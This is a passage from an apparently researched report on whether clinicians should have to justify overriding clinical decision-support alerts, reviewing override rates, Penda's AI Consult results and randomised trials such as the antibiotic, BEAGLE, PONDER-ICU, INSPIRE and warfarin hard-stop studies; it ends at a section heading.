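Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. At the start this was 35 to 40 per cent whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so showing the alerts had changed very little. Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and managers told each clinician how often they left a warning unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who could not. The reduction in treatment errors was about 4 per cent in the first month, too small to distinguish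 from chance, and 13 per cent afterwards.

Clinicians did not have to write a reason for ignoring the advice at any stage. A hospital considering a justification rule should therefore compare it with voluntary use plus coaching, as well as with software that it installs and leaves alone. How much the coaching contributed is uncertain, because the software improved at about the same time. Ranking clinicians against their colleagues also puts pressure on them, even when they remain free to decide. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end.

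Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which any part of the record was marked red on its first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent, with no similar fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, and it may be, but clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoid warnings. The physicians who rated the visits could not rule this out, because they saw only the same notes.

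Those ratings suggest that the red warnings were informative but far from perfect. The physicians found an important treatment error in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, compared with 34 per cent of those that ended green. Pairs of physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly about what counted as an important error.

Ignoring advice can still harm patients. Of seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool, three involved alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if someone had seen and followed them. One patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died after the model had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably, and requiring clinicians to justify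 ignoring an alert would not help if the alert never appeared.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

Most evidence on overrides comes from simpler algorithms, which use fixed rules to warn doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations when they prescribe. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of these alerts. Override rates have changed little since, despite nearly two decades of newer software. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that clinicians overrode 90 per cent of warnings about drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported a rate of 79.8 per cent,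 with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

A high override rate is a problem only if the overrides are wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked a sample of overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the individual studies the paper lists.

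| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 61–85% | 57–83% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug combination | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Doctors who override allergy alerts are nearly always right by this standard, often because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. For alerts about drug combinations and kidney function, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies by hospital. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overridden warnings about drug combinations from the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage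 to the heart. The software in that study already left out many unimportant warnings. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, or 29.4 per cent.

The grades reflect each study's criteria as well as whether the doctor was right. Poly and colleagues explain that reviewers accepted an override when the doctor's stated reason met the study's criteria, and one common reason was a promise to monitor the patient. A reviewer who accepts that promise without checking whether the monitoring took place will count more overrides as appropriate than one who checks. Differences in the criteria and in the alerts probably account for some of the very wide spread in the grades.

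Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, did not rely on doctors' stated reasons for overriding alerts, because their software did not collect any. Instead, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse read the charts behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3 per cent) clinically relevant. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, of which 340 were irrelevant, so by that count about 96 per cent of overrides were appropriate. But doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, more than half.

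The Seoul sample makes the software look worse than it was overall, because Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. It also shows that override rates taken from software logs can be too low. The log recorded 182 alerts as accepted, but the charts showed that in at least 155 of those cases doctors had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 59.6 per cent of 1,243 alerts. In most cases they chose a reason such as planning to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. One high reading is often a poor basis for a new prescription, so the delay may have been sensible if somebody followed up.

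Clinicians can be more willing to follow alerts that are better targeted. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes warnings that appeared only for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37 per cent. Almost all of the overrides involved patients with a record of using such painkillers before, for whom the override rate was 60 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for everyone else. Clinicians were evidently responding to differences between patients, although having tolerated a drug once does not guarantee that it is safe now.

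Alerts can improve prescribing even when doctors dismiss most of them, because some orders still change. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found better prescribing in 58. Randomised trials showed a benefit less often (8 of 13), and most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those reported an improvement.

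### Scans for lung clots

Scans provide a firmer test than reviewers' opinions because they show whether the patient had the disease. In an American teaching hospital's emergency department, software applied the Wells score, a points-based estimate of the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, whenever a clinician ordered a CT scan of the lung arteries. If a patient scored 4 or less, the software advised a D-dimer blood test first, since a normal result makes a clot very unlikely in such patients.

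Between January 2011 and August 2013, doctors overrode this advice in 589 of 2,993 scans, nearly always by skipping the blood test. Of the 589 scans, 25 (4.2 per cent) found a clot, compared with 11.2 per cent of the scans that followed the advice. After adjustment for patients' risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were about half as high when doctors overrode the advice. So, on average, the rule was better than the doctors at picking out patients who needed a scan.

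The 25 clots do not show that 25 overrides were appropriate. The software had recommended a blood test before the scan, and a raised result would have supported going ahead. None of the 26 scans that doctors ordered despite a normal blood test found a clot. Following the advice would usually have meant a short delay for these patients, while overriding it exposed most of them to radiation and contrast dye needlessly.

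The gap was narrower for patients already in hospital. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* reports a study from Massachusetts General Hospital in which scans found a clot 18.3 per cent of the time when doctors followed a similar tool and 14.2 per cent when they ignored it. Scans ordered against the tool's advice still often found clots, perhaps because inpatients are sicker and a simple score captures less of what their doctors know. Use of the scan fell by 7.4 per cent after the hospital introduced the tool, even though doctors could ignore it. But the proportion of all scans that found a clot did not change, though it should have risen if the tool had mainly removed needless scans.

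Doctors' unaided judgement also did fairly well in *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, a study of 1,566 emergency patients. Scans that doctors seem to have ordered on a hunch, with no blood test or mention of a score in the record, found a clot in 15 per cent of cases, close to the 17 per cent for all scans. When doctors skipped a step in one of four standard rules, scans found a clot in only 6 to 13 per cent of cases. All these comparisons leave out patients who were not scanned, so they cannot show how many clots each approach missed.

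### Wasted advice or poor alerts

Based on reviewers' counts and the net-benefit model's break-even formula, a justification rule for the Seoul alerts would have to be about 23 times as effective at deterring wrong overrides as right ones to break even. No evidence suggests that asking for a reason is nearly that selective, so those alerts should be fixed or removed instead. For the primary care warnings about drug combinations, the rule would need to be about twice as effective against wrong overrides. For the kidney alerts, it could be twice as effective against right overrides as wrong ones and still do more good than harm. These estimates assume that wrongly overriding an alert and wrongly following one do equal harm, and that writing reasons takes no time.

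By the same calculation, AI Consult looks like a good candidate for a rule, since at least 521 departures from its red alerts were unjustified and at most 284 were justified. Clinicians who were free to ignore the tool probably did ignore good advice. But the formula also depends on how much harm each wrong departure does, and the trial suggests that a rule could prevent little harm. Treatment failed within two weeks for about 22 in every 1,000 patients whose officers had the tool. Even perfect compliance could not have prevented more than those 22 failures, and some of those patients would have done badly with any treatment. In the earlier study, clinicians still left a red warning unresolved in about 200 of every 1,000 visits after coaching. If a rule had required a reason each time and nobody had changed their behaviour, clinicians would have written at least 200 explanations per 1,000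 visits, when at most 22 failures could have been prevented.

None of these studies tested a predictive model. The language model's results come from one version of one tool, in clinics that already audited their staff's work. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that richer countries, where standards of care are already high, would need their own evaluation. A newer model might give better advice, but Penda's first month suggests that clinicians do not act on advice just because it is good.

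## Do required justifications change care, and do patients do better?

Penda got clinicians to act on more of its software's advice through coaching, without asking them to explain themselves. Asking for an explanation might work better, and researchers have tried it in a few randomised trials. The larger of the two antibiotic trials of accountable justification, published in JAMA in 2016, is the closest to an override-justification rule.

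### Antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu

The trial involved 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Its software applied a fixed rule that adults with colds, acute bronchitis or flu should not get antibiotics unless another condition calls for them. All the clinicians took a short course on the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months.

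Accountable justification prompted clinicians for a written reason and put a default line in the chart if they left it blank. Suggested alternatives showed a list of other treatments when the clinician entered the diagnosis. Peer comparison was a regular email about the clinician's own prescribing. Clinicians outside the best tenth got one headed "You are not a top performer", according to the protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. Practices could have any combination of the three interventions, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately.

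| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, possibly due to chance |

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points for accountable justification, so the prompt very probably did reduce prescribing. But prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, which had no prompt, list or emails. The course, the knowledge that researchers were counting prescriptions and a general trend towards fewer antibiotics may all have contributed. A hospital that introduced the rule without a comparison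 group would have credited it with the whole fall of 18 points, although the rule accounted for only about seven.

In the earlier pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic cut inappropriate prescribing from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent. Those with the justification prompt did no better than those without it (odds ratio 0.98, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29), so the overall fall is not evidence that the prompt worked. The researchers suspected a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. Clinicians in the same clinic may also have influenced one another. The trial year had only 46 inappropriate prescriptions, too few to detect a moderate effect, so the pilot doesn't contradict the larger trial.

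The researchers also checked whether doctors in the pilot were avoiding the prompt by changing the diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe antibiotics for a cold can record it as sinusitis, for which they are sometimes appropriate. The researchers found no sign of this in the mix of diagnoses.

### How much did the written reason contribute?

Even the justification prompt combined several influences. Its designers expected it to work by signalling that prescribing was against professional standards, exposing the decision to colleagues and making not prescribing the easier choice. The trial measured only the combined effect. If most of that effect came from the effort of typing, any tedious form might have worked as well, and nobody would need to read the reasons.

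The other interventions give some idea of what an alert or social pressure can do without requiring clinicians to give a reason. Suggested alternatives also appeared on the clinician's screen, and their estimated effect was only two points smaller than that of accountable justification, though less certain. Peer comparison, which put pressure on clinicians without interrupting any prescription, had a similar effect. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the three. The trial is therefore good evidence that a justification prompt works better than education alone, but weak evidence that it works better than telling clinicians how they compare with their peers, which Penda also did.

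The clinicians had volunteered, and either they or their clinics received about $1,200 for each full-time participant. A hospital rule would also apply to clinicians who resent it, and they may put less effort into writing their reasons.

### Did patients come to harm?

The trial provides weaker evidence about patients than about prescriptions. Patients returned with a possible bacterial infection after 0.4 per cent of visits in control practices, compared with 1.4 per cent in practices that had both accountable justification and peer comparison. This was one of seven combinations of interventions, so the difference could be due to chance. Alternatively, clinicians under pressure from both interventions may sometimes have withheld an antibiotic that the patient needed.

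If the increase is real, it amounts to about 10 more return visits per 1,000. The prompt's seven-point effect would prevent about 70 unnecessary prescriptions over the same number of visits, and adding peer comparison would probably prevent more. On those figures, the policy does more good than harm unless one extra return visit is worse than seven unnecessary courses of antibiotics. That depends on why the patient came back, and the return rate doesn't distinguish a lingering cough from a missed pneumonia, which can be dangerous.

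The benefits to patients are also hard to detect in a trial like this. Unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects in a minority of patients, and the bacterial resistance they promote mostly harms people outside the trial. Prescribing rates are a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes here, because the case against antibiotics for ordinary colds doesn't depend on this trial. Such a process measure would be a poor substitute when the right decision is less clear.

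### When the prompts stopped

After 18 months, the researchers stopped the interventions and followed prescribing for another year. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent in practices that had used the justification prompt, while it continued to fall in control practices, from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent. The gap shrank from 8.1 to 1.6 percentage points, so about four-fifths of the prompt's advantage disappeared. In practices that had used peer comparison, the rate rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent and stayed significantly below the control rate.

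CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports two explanations suggested by the researchers. Clinicians may have quickly noticed that the prompts had stopped, whereas the end of a monthly email is easier to miss. The emails may also have led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity.

The relapse also fits the theory that people conform when they know what their audience wants. Doctors who had withheld antibiotics to avoid writing an awkward note had no reason to continue once the prompt was gone, whereas doctors it had persuaded would have continued. Forgetting would produce much the same pattern. Either way, a hospital shouldn't expect the effect to last if it uses the rule as training for a year and then removes it. Jason Doctor, one of the researchers, told Healio that such prompts should stay in place because they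 cost little.

### Unneeded tests and treatment in older patients

Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to three kinds of overuse in older people, in a trial called BEAGLE. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, report results from 371 clinicians in 60 clinics belonging to one Chicago-area health system. Half the clinics had a short online course, and the other half had the course plus alerts for 18 months from September 2020. All of the health system's eligible clinics took part, not just volunteers, so the trial was closer to a hospital rule than the antibiotic trial was.

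The alerts applied fixed rules based on advice from the American Geriatrics Society. One discouraged PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over. Another discouraged urine tests in women aged 65 or over who had no specific symptom or other reason for one. The third was for people aged 75 or over with diabetes who were taking insulin or similar drugs although their blood sugar was already low. In these patients, more treatment brings little benefit and can push blood sugar dangerously low.

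The alerts also used warnings and social pressure. The urine alert listed harms such as false positives and unnecessary antibiotics. The PSA alert showed clinicians that most of their colleagues rarely or never ordered the test in men over 75. The diabetes alert gave reasonable blood sugar targets. Only the PSA and urine alerts prompted clinicians to write a reason, which appeared in the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". If the clinician wrote nothing, the entry read "No justification given".

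| Alert | Written reason requested? | Annual rate per 100 patients, clinics with alerts | Annual rate per 100 patients, clinics without | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA test | Yes | 32.0 to 28.5 | 28.2 to 32.4 | 8.7 fewer |
| Urine test without a specific reason | Yes | 33.7 to 24.2 | 27.3 to 24.9 | 5.5 fewer |
| Diabetes overtreatment | No | 20.0 to 16.7 | 15.9 to 15.9 | 1.4 fewer |

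After adjustment, PSA testing fell by 0.4 per 100 men in clinics with alerts but rose by 8.2 per 100 in clinics without them. The alerts seem mainly to have prevented an increase. Testing may have risen in the other clinics because the trial began during the pandemic, when clinics were returning to routine care.

An error in the randomisation had also left the groups unbalanced. Before the trial, the average clinic in the alert group tested 30.9 of every 100 eligible men, compared with 18.7 in the other group. High rates often fall on their own and low rates rise, which would make the alerts look more effective than they were. Persell and colleagues adjusted for the imbalance, but the results after the alerts stopped are more reassuring. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that Petito and colleagues followed the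 clinics for another year, and that PSA testing rose in those that had lost the alerts but not in the others. This is what one would expect if the alerts had been reducing testing.

### Fewer urine tests or better records?

The urine result shows how a justification rule can improve a measure more than it improves care. The measure was the share of women given a urine test who had no diagnosis code giving a specific reason for it. Clinicians can lower that share by ordering fewer unnecessary tests, or by ordering the same tests and remembering to enter a reason such as "painful urination". A prompt that asks for a reason is likely to remind them to enter one.

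Persell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their other figures suggest that both things happened. Urine analyses of all kinds fell by about 1 per 100 women compared with the control clinics. The raw number of women who had a urine test in a year also fell more in clinics with alerts, from 5,893 to 4,264 (28 per cent), compared with a 12 per cent fall in the other clinics. These counts aren't adjusted for how many women visited or for differences between the clinics, so they can't show how much of the 5.5-point difference was real.

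The alert included a warning that unnecessary tests lead to unnecessary antibiotics. If so, fewer tests should have led to fewer antibiotic prescriptions for urinary infections, but these did not fall significantly in the trial. The alert's effect on the total number of tests may have been too small to reduce prescribing.

Unlike PSA testing, the urine measure stayed lower after the alerts ended. Clinicians may have learned that many of these tests were pointless, or they may simply have got used to entering a code. Either would produce the same data. Both alerts required a reason but only one effect lasted the year, so requiring a reason doesn't by itself determine whether an effect lasts.

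### Possible harm to patients with diabetes

The clearest warning about patient outcomes in BEAGLE comes from the alert that did not ask for a reason. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, the number who later had poor control rose from 5 of 499 to 22 of 782 in clinics with alerts, and went from 10 of 406 to 11 of 668 in control clinics. After adjustment, poor control rose by about one patient in 200 relative to the control clinics.

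Emergency or hospital care for high blood sugar rose instead, from 4 patients to 10 in clinics with alerts and from 1 to 19 in those without, a difference that could be due to chance. So few patients were affected that neither result is firm. If clinicians did withdraw treatment from people who needed it, a request for written reasons wasn't the cause, because this alert didn't include one. A justification rule could have the same effect, though, because it would make the advice harder to resist. The small reduction in overtreatment had disappeared a year after the alerts ended.

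For the urine alert, emergency and hospital visits for urinary infection or sepsis did not clearly differ between the groups, which is modest reassurance that clinicians weren't missing serious infections. For PSA testing, biopsies, prostate scans and new cancer diagnoses did not differ significantly during the 18 months. This is less reassuring, because the harm from a missed prostate cancer and the benefits of avoiding an unnecessary biopsy may both take years to appear.

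### Reasons or warnings?

The two BEAGLE alerts that asked for reasons had larger effects than the one that didn't, but asking for reasons may not explain the difference because the alerts concerned very different decisions. A doctor can avoid a PSA test by doing nothing, whereas reducing a diabetes drug means changing a treatment that seems to be working and perhaps persuading the patient. Persell and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the results came from having an alert at all or from its particular contents, since they compared the whole package with education alone.

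Two studies of alerts that did not ask for a reason offer limited evidence. In a randomised trial by Ho and colleagues, alerts that only stated the recommendations, without describing harms or comparing clinicians with colleagues, did not significantly reduce overuse. But PSA testing fell after a Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles introduced an alert that only advised against the test. That study had no randomised comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

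Alerts against unnecessary care have a mixed record more generally. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, found 28 studies of such alerts in primary care. Twelve reported favourable results, five mixed results and five no effect. The other six gave no quantitative results or didn't test for statistical significance. A plain alert may therefore work as well as a rule requiring justification, and a hospital would need to compare the two directly to know whether the reasons are worth collecting.

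### A reason for not offering comfort care

In the PONDER-ICU trial, researchers asked clinicians for reasons when they did not do something that guidelines recommend, whereas clinicians in the antibiotic trial and BEAGLE gave reasons for doing something that guidelines discouraged. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PONDER-ICU trial, which covered 3,500 intensive care stays at 10 hospitals. The patients had serious chronic illnesses and had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. For such patients, guidelines recommend that clinicians consider the likely outcome and offer comfort-focused care as an alternative to prolonging life.

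The trial compared usual care with two prompts, used separately and together. One prompt asked clinicians to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other asked them either to confirm that they had offered a comfort-focused alternative or to explain why not. GeriPal's *Nudges for prognosis and comfort care in the ICU*, a podcast page about the trial, describes this second prompt as accountable justification. Both prompts applied a general standard to everyone in the group, and neither asked clinicians to justify disagreeing with an algorithm about a particular patient.

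This is the only trial in the set that mainly measured patient outcomes rather than orders. The primary outcome was length of hospital stay, with every death counted as a very long stay so that an early death wouldn't look like a quick recovery. None of the prompts made a clear difference to this outcome or to deaths in hospital, which occurred in 35.7 per cent of stays.

The comfort-care prompt did change care. When it was used alone, 10.9 per cent of patients left hospital for a hospice, which cares for people near the end of life, compared with 7.3 per cent under usual care. Doctors also ordered comfort care sooner, after 3.6 days rather than 4.5. Discharges to hospice also rose in the group with both prompts. The prognosis prompt alone had no such effect, which suggests that the change came from requiring doctors to offer comfort care or explain why not.

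These findings deserve some caution because Courtright and colleagues examined 22 secondary outcomes, and chance alone could easily have produced one positive result. Still, two related changes that both match the purpose of the prompt are more convincing than two unrelated ones would be. Hospice care is a better outcome for someone who wants it, but a higher rate doesn't show that clinicians offered it to the right people, so it is harder to tell whether patients were better off.

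Even in a trial, clinicians completed only 75 per cent of the requested documents. A hospital with a compulsory rule would have to decide what to do about the rest. Blocking further work until the form is complete would make the prompt for a reason closer to a hard stop.

### Antibiotic prompts based on predicted risk

The INSPIRE trials have the closest link to AI because their prompts came from a predictive model. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024), Gohil, Septimus and colleagues studied adults who came into 59 American hospitals with pneumonia but didn't need intensive care at first. Doctors often give such patients broad antibiotics, which kill a wider range of bacteria, in case the infection is resistant to the standard ones. It usually isn't, and broad antibiotics encourage resistance and can cause other infections.

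The researchers built the model from the records of 199,903 earlier patients, using a method that repeatedly splits patients into higher- and lower-risk groups. They considered more than 50 factors, including past infections, recent antibiotics and the frequency of resistant bacteria at each hospital. If a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic for pneumonia and the patient's risk of a resistant infection was below 10 per cent, a prompt recommended a standard drug. The doctor could switch with one click or override the prompt and keep the original order. As Gohil and colleagues describe it, the prompt was a soft stop that did not require doctors to justify an override.

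The prompts cut the use of broad antibiotics during the first three days by 28.4 per cent compared with routine practice. The share of patients who received any broad antibiotic fell from 50.0 to 38.1 per cent in hospitals with prompts, and from 51.5 to 50.1 per cent in the others. The hospitals with prompts also had monthly coaching and reports on prescribing by individual clinicians. Part of the fall came from doctors choosing a standard drug before any prompt could appear, so the coaching and reports, or what doctors had learned from earlier prompts, may explain some of it.

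Every hospital in the trial already required doctors to enter the reason for an antibiotic order. In the comparison hospitals, which had this requirement but no prompts, half the patients were still on broad antibiotics. A reason such as "pneumonia" explains why a patient needs an antibiotic but not why a standard one would be inadequate. To affect this decision, a justification rule would have to require doctors to explain specifically why they were rejecting the recommended drug.

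The prompts apparently did not harm patients. In hospitals with prompts, 6.7 per cent of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9 per cent in the other hospitals, and stays were about as long. The confidence interval for the rate of transfer to intensive care was 11 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so a modest increase remains possible. There was also no sign that patients recovered faster, which is to be expected if most needed only the standard drug. Any benefit would come from less resistance and fewer complications later.

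Related trials have found similar effects. In patients with skin and soft tissue infections, the prompts reduced the use of certain broad antibiotics by 28 per cent without increasing admissions to intensive care, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025). The benefit continued through the rest of the hospital stay, even though the prompts appeared only in the first three days, according to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*. This shows that one decision had a lasting effect on a patient's treatment, but doctors might still have returned to their old habits if the prompts had been removed.

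The pneumonia model's advice was unusually safe to follow. The model classed more than 96 per cent of patients as low-risk, and fewer than 2 per cent of those later had a positive culture for a resistant organism. So if doctors overrode the advice at random among low-risk patients, at least 98 of every 100 overrides would be wrong, judged by culture results. A policy that deterred the same share of right and wrong overrides would do more good than harm unless delaying the right drug for a resistant infection was at least about 49 times as harmful as giving an unnecessary broad-spectrum one. Doctors probably override more often in the patients who worry them most, and cultures miss some infections, so the real ratio of wrong to right overrides is lower, though still far higher than for most of the drug alerts that reviewers have graded.

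The same figures show that a fixed rule telling doctors to start everyone on the standard drug would have given the same advice for nearly every patient, so the model is less of a test of AI than it first appears. The model may have added reassurance, since doctors could see that the estimate took the patient's own history into account. INSPIRE hardly tested whether doctors would trust a model that divides its recommendations more evenly or is wrong more often.

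### The trials compared

The table shows effects relative to each trial's comparison group. It lists BEAGLE's three alerts separately because only two of them prompted clinicians for a reason.

| Trial | Algorithm | What clinicians had to do | Process outcome | Patient outcome | After the prompts ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu | Fixed rule | Write a reason, or have the chart show that they gave none | 7.0 points less inappropriate prescribing | More return visits when combined with peer comparison | Most of the effect gone within a year |
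| BEAGLE, PSA tests | Fixed rule | Same | 8.7 fewer tests per 100 men | Too early to judge | Testing rose again |
| BEAGLE, urine tests | Fixed rule | Same | 5.5 fewer per 100 tested women without a recorded reason | No clear change in emergency care | Effect lasted at least a year |
| BEAGLE, diabetes | Fixed rule | See a warning, with no reason requested | 1.4 fewer overtreated per 100 patients | Possibly more poor blood sugar control | Effect gone within a year |
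| PONDER-ICU, comfort-care prompt | Guideline applied to a defined group | Record an offer of comfort care or a reason for not making one | Earlier comfort-care orders, more hospice discharges | No clear change in length of stay or deaths | No data |
| INSPIRE, pneumonia | Predictive model | Accept or override | 28.4% less use of broad antibiotics | No clear change in intensive care transfers or length of stay | No data |

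None of these trials tested a justification rule on recommendations that software had learned from data. The written reasons concerned fixed rules and guidelines, and doctors could override the one predictive model without a written justification. Together, these results don't show that requiring a reason would make a predictive model's advice work even better. The requirement may only add work if doctors already follow good advice after a single click, and it may deter overrides that protect patients if the model is less reliable than INSPIRE's.

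Advice from a language model is even less like what these trials tested. The antibiotic prompt made one recommendation, which a doctor either followed or didn't, but Penda's clinicians followed most red alerts only in part.

The missing trial of required justifications could adapt INSPIRE's design. INSPIRE's software calculated each patient's risk of a resistant infection in all 59 hospitals but showed prompts in only half of them. Researchers could show the same prompts in every hospital and require a written reason for overriding them in a randomly chosen half. They could then use the recorded risks and later culture results, which identify many resistant infections, to check whether the requirement mostly stopped unnecessary broad antibiotics or also stopped some that patients needed.

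## What happens when the software blocks the action?

Doctors in INSPIRE could overrule the prompt with one click, and doctors in the antibiotic and BEAGLE trials could leave the reason blank. Some hospitals go further and block the order itself. The best evidence on the effects of blocking comes from a randomised trial of a near-total block, which Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and published in 2010.

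### A drug combination that took a phone call to order

The block applied to the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking them together raises the risk of bleeding, and Penn Medicine quotes Strom as calling this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter. The software used a fixed rule. A warning appeared and the order did not go through if a clinician ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other.

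HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways to get an exception. The clinician could enter on the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly threatens people with weak immune systems. For any other reason, the clinician had to leave the ordering system and telephone the pharmacist, which was deliberately inconvenient.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the block or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned prescribers about the combination. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) without it.

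The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after six months, because the block had delayed drugs that four patients needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None was harmed. But David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital pointed out in an editorial that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin.

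Strom thought the clinicians had probably got distracted halfway through prescribing and never made the call. If so, the trial's measure of success is flawed, because it counts a forgotten call as a desired response when the clinician does not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Some of the 57 per cent may therefore have been lapses in care. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, and some, such as certain people with HIV, have good reason to.

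At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 blocked orders anyway. The block therefore stopped about 85 more and caused four known delays. By the net-benefit formula, it did more good than harm unless one delay was over 21 times as harmful as letting one combination through. That ratio overstates the block's benefit, though, because a pharmacist's call could still change a control patient's prescription after the ten minutes were up.

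The ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead only if somebody monitored the patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals would have seen a fourfold improvement and had no reason to stop. Instead, they abandoned the block (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016).

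### A softer alert that asked for a reason

The same group also tried a milder alert for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another pair that can cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) included 1,963 clinicians. Half saw a standard commercial alert that needed no response, and the others saw one that they had to answer. To override it, they had to pause and enter a specific reason, according to the University of Pennsylvania's registry entry, *Warfarin and Non Steroidal Anti Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

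This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing an override-justification rule on drug alerts, and it did not work. Clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of 464 new alerts (25 per cent) and 154 of 560 standard ones (28 per cent). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22 per cent higher with the new alert, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 31 per cent lower to 116 per cent higher. The new alert could still have a modest benefit, but not one close to the effect of the block.

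Asking for a reason can work, since the prompt in the antibiotic trial did reduce prescribing. That prompt told doctors that colleagues would see the reason in the chart, whereas the registry entry for the painkiller trial doesn't mention anyone reading it. If doctors don't know of anyone who will read their reasons, giving one may only add typing. The drugs also differ, because a doctor who withholds an antibiotic for a cold can do nothing instead, while a patient in pain still needs some treatment.

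The gap between 57 and 25 per cent also cannot be attributed entirely to the telephone call, because the two trials involved different drugs and different comparison groups, and no one randomly assigned clinicians to a block or a reason box for the same order.

### What reviews of hard stops have found

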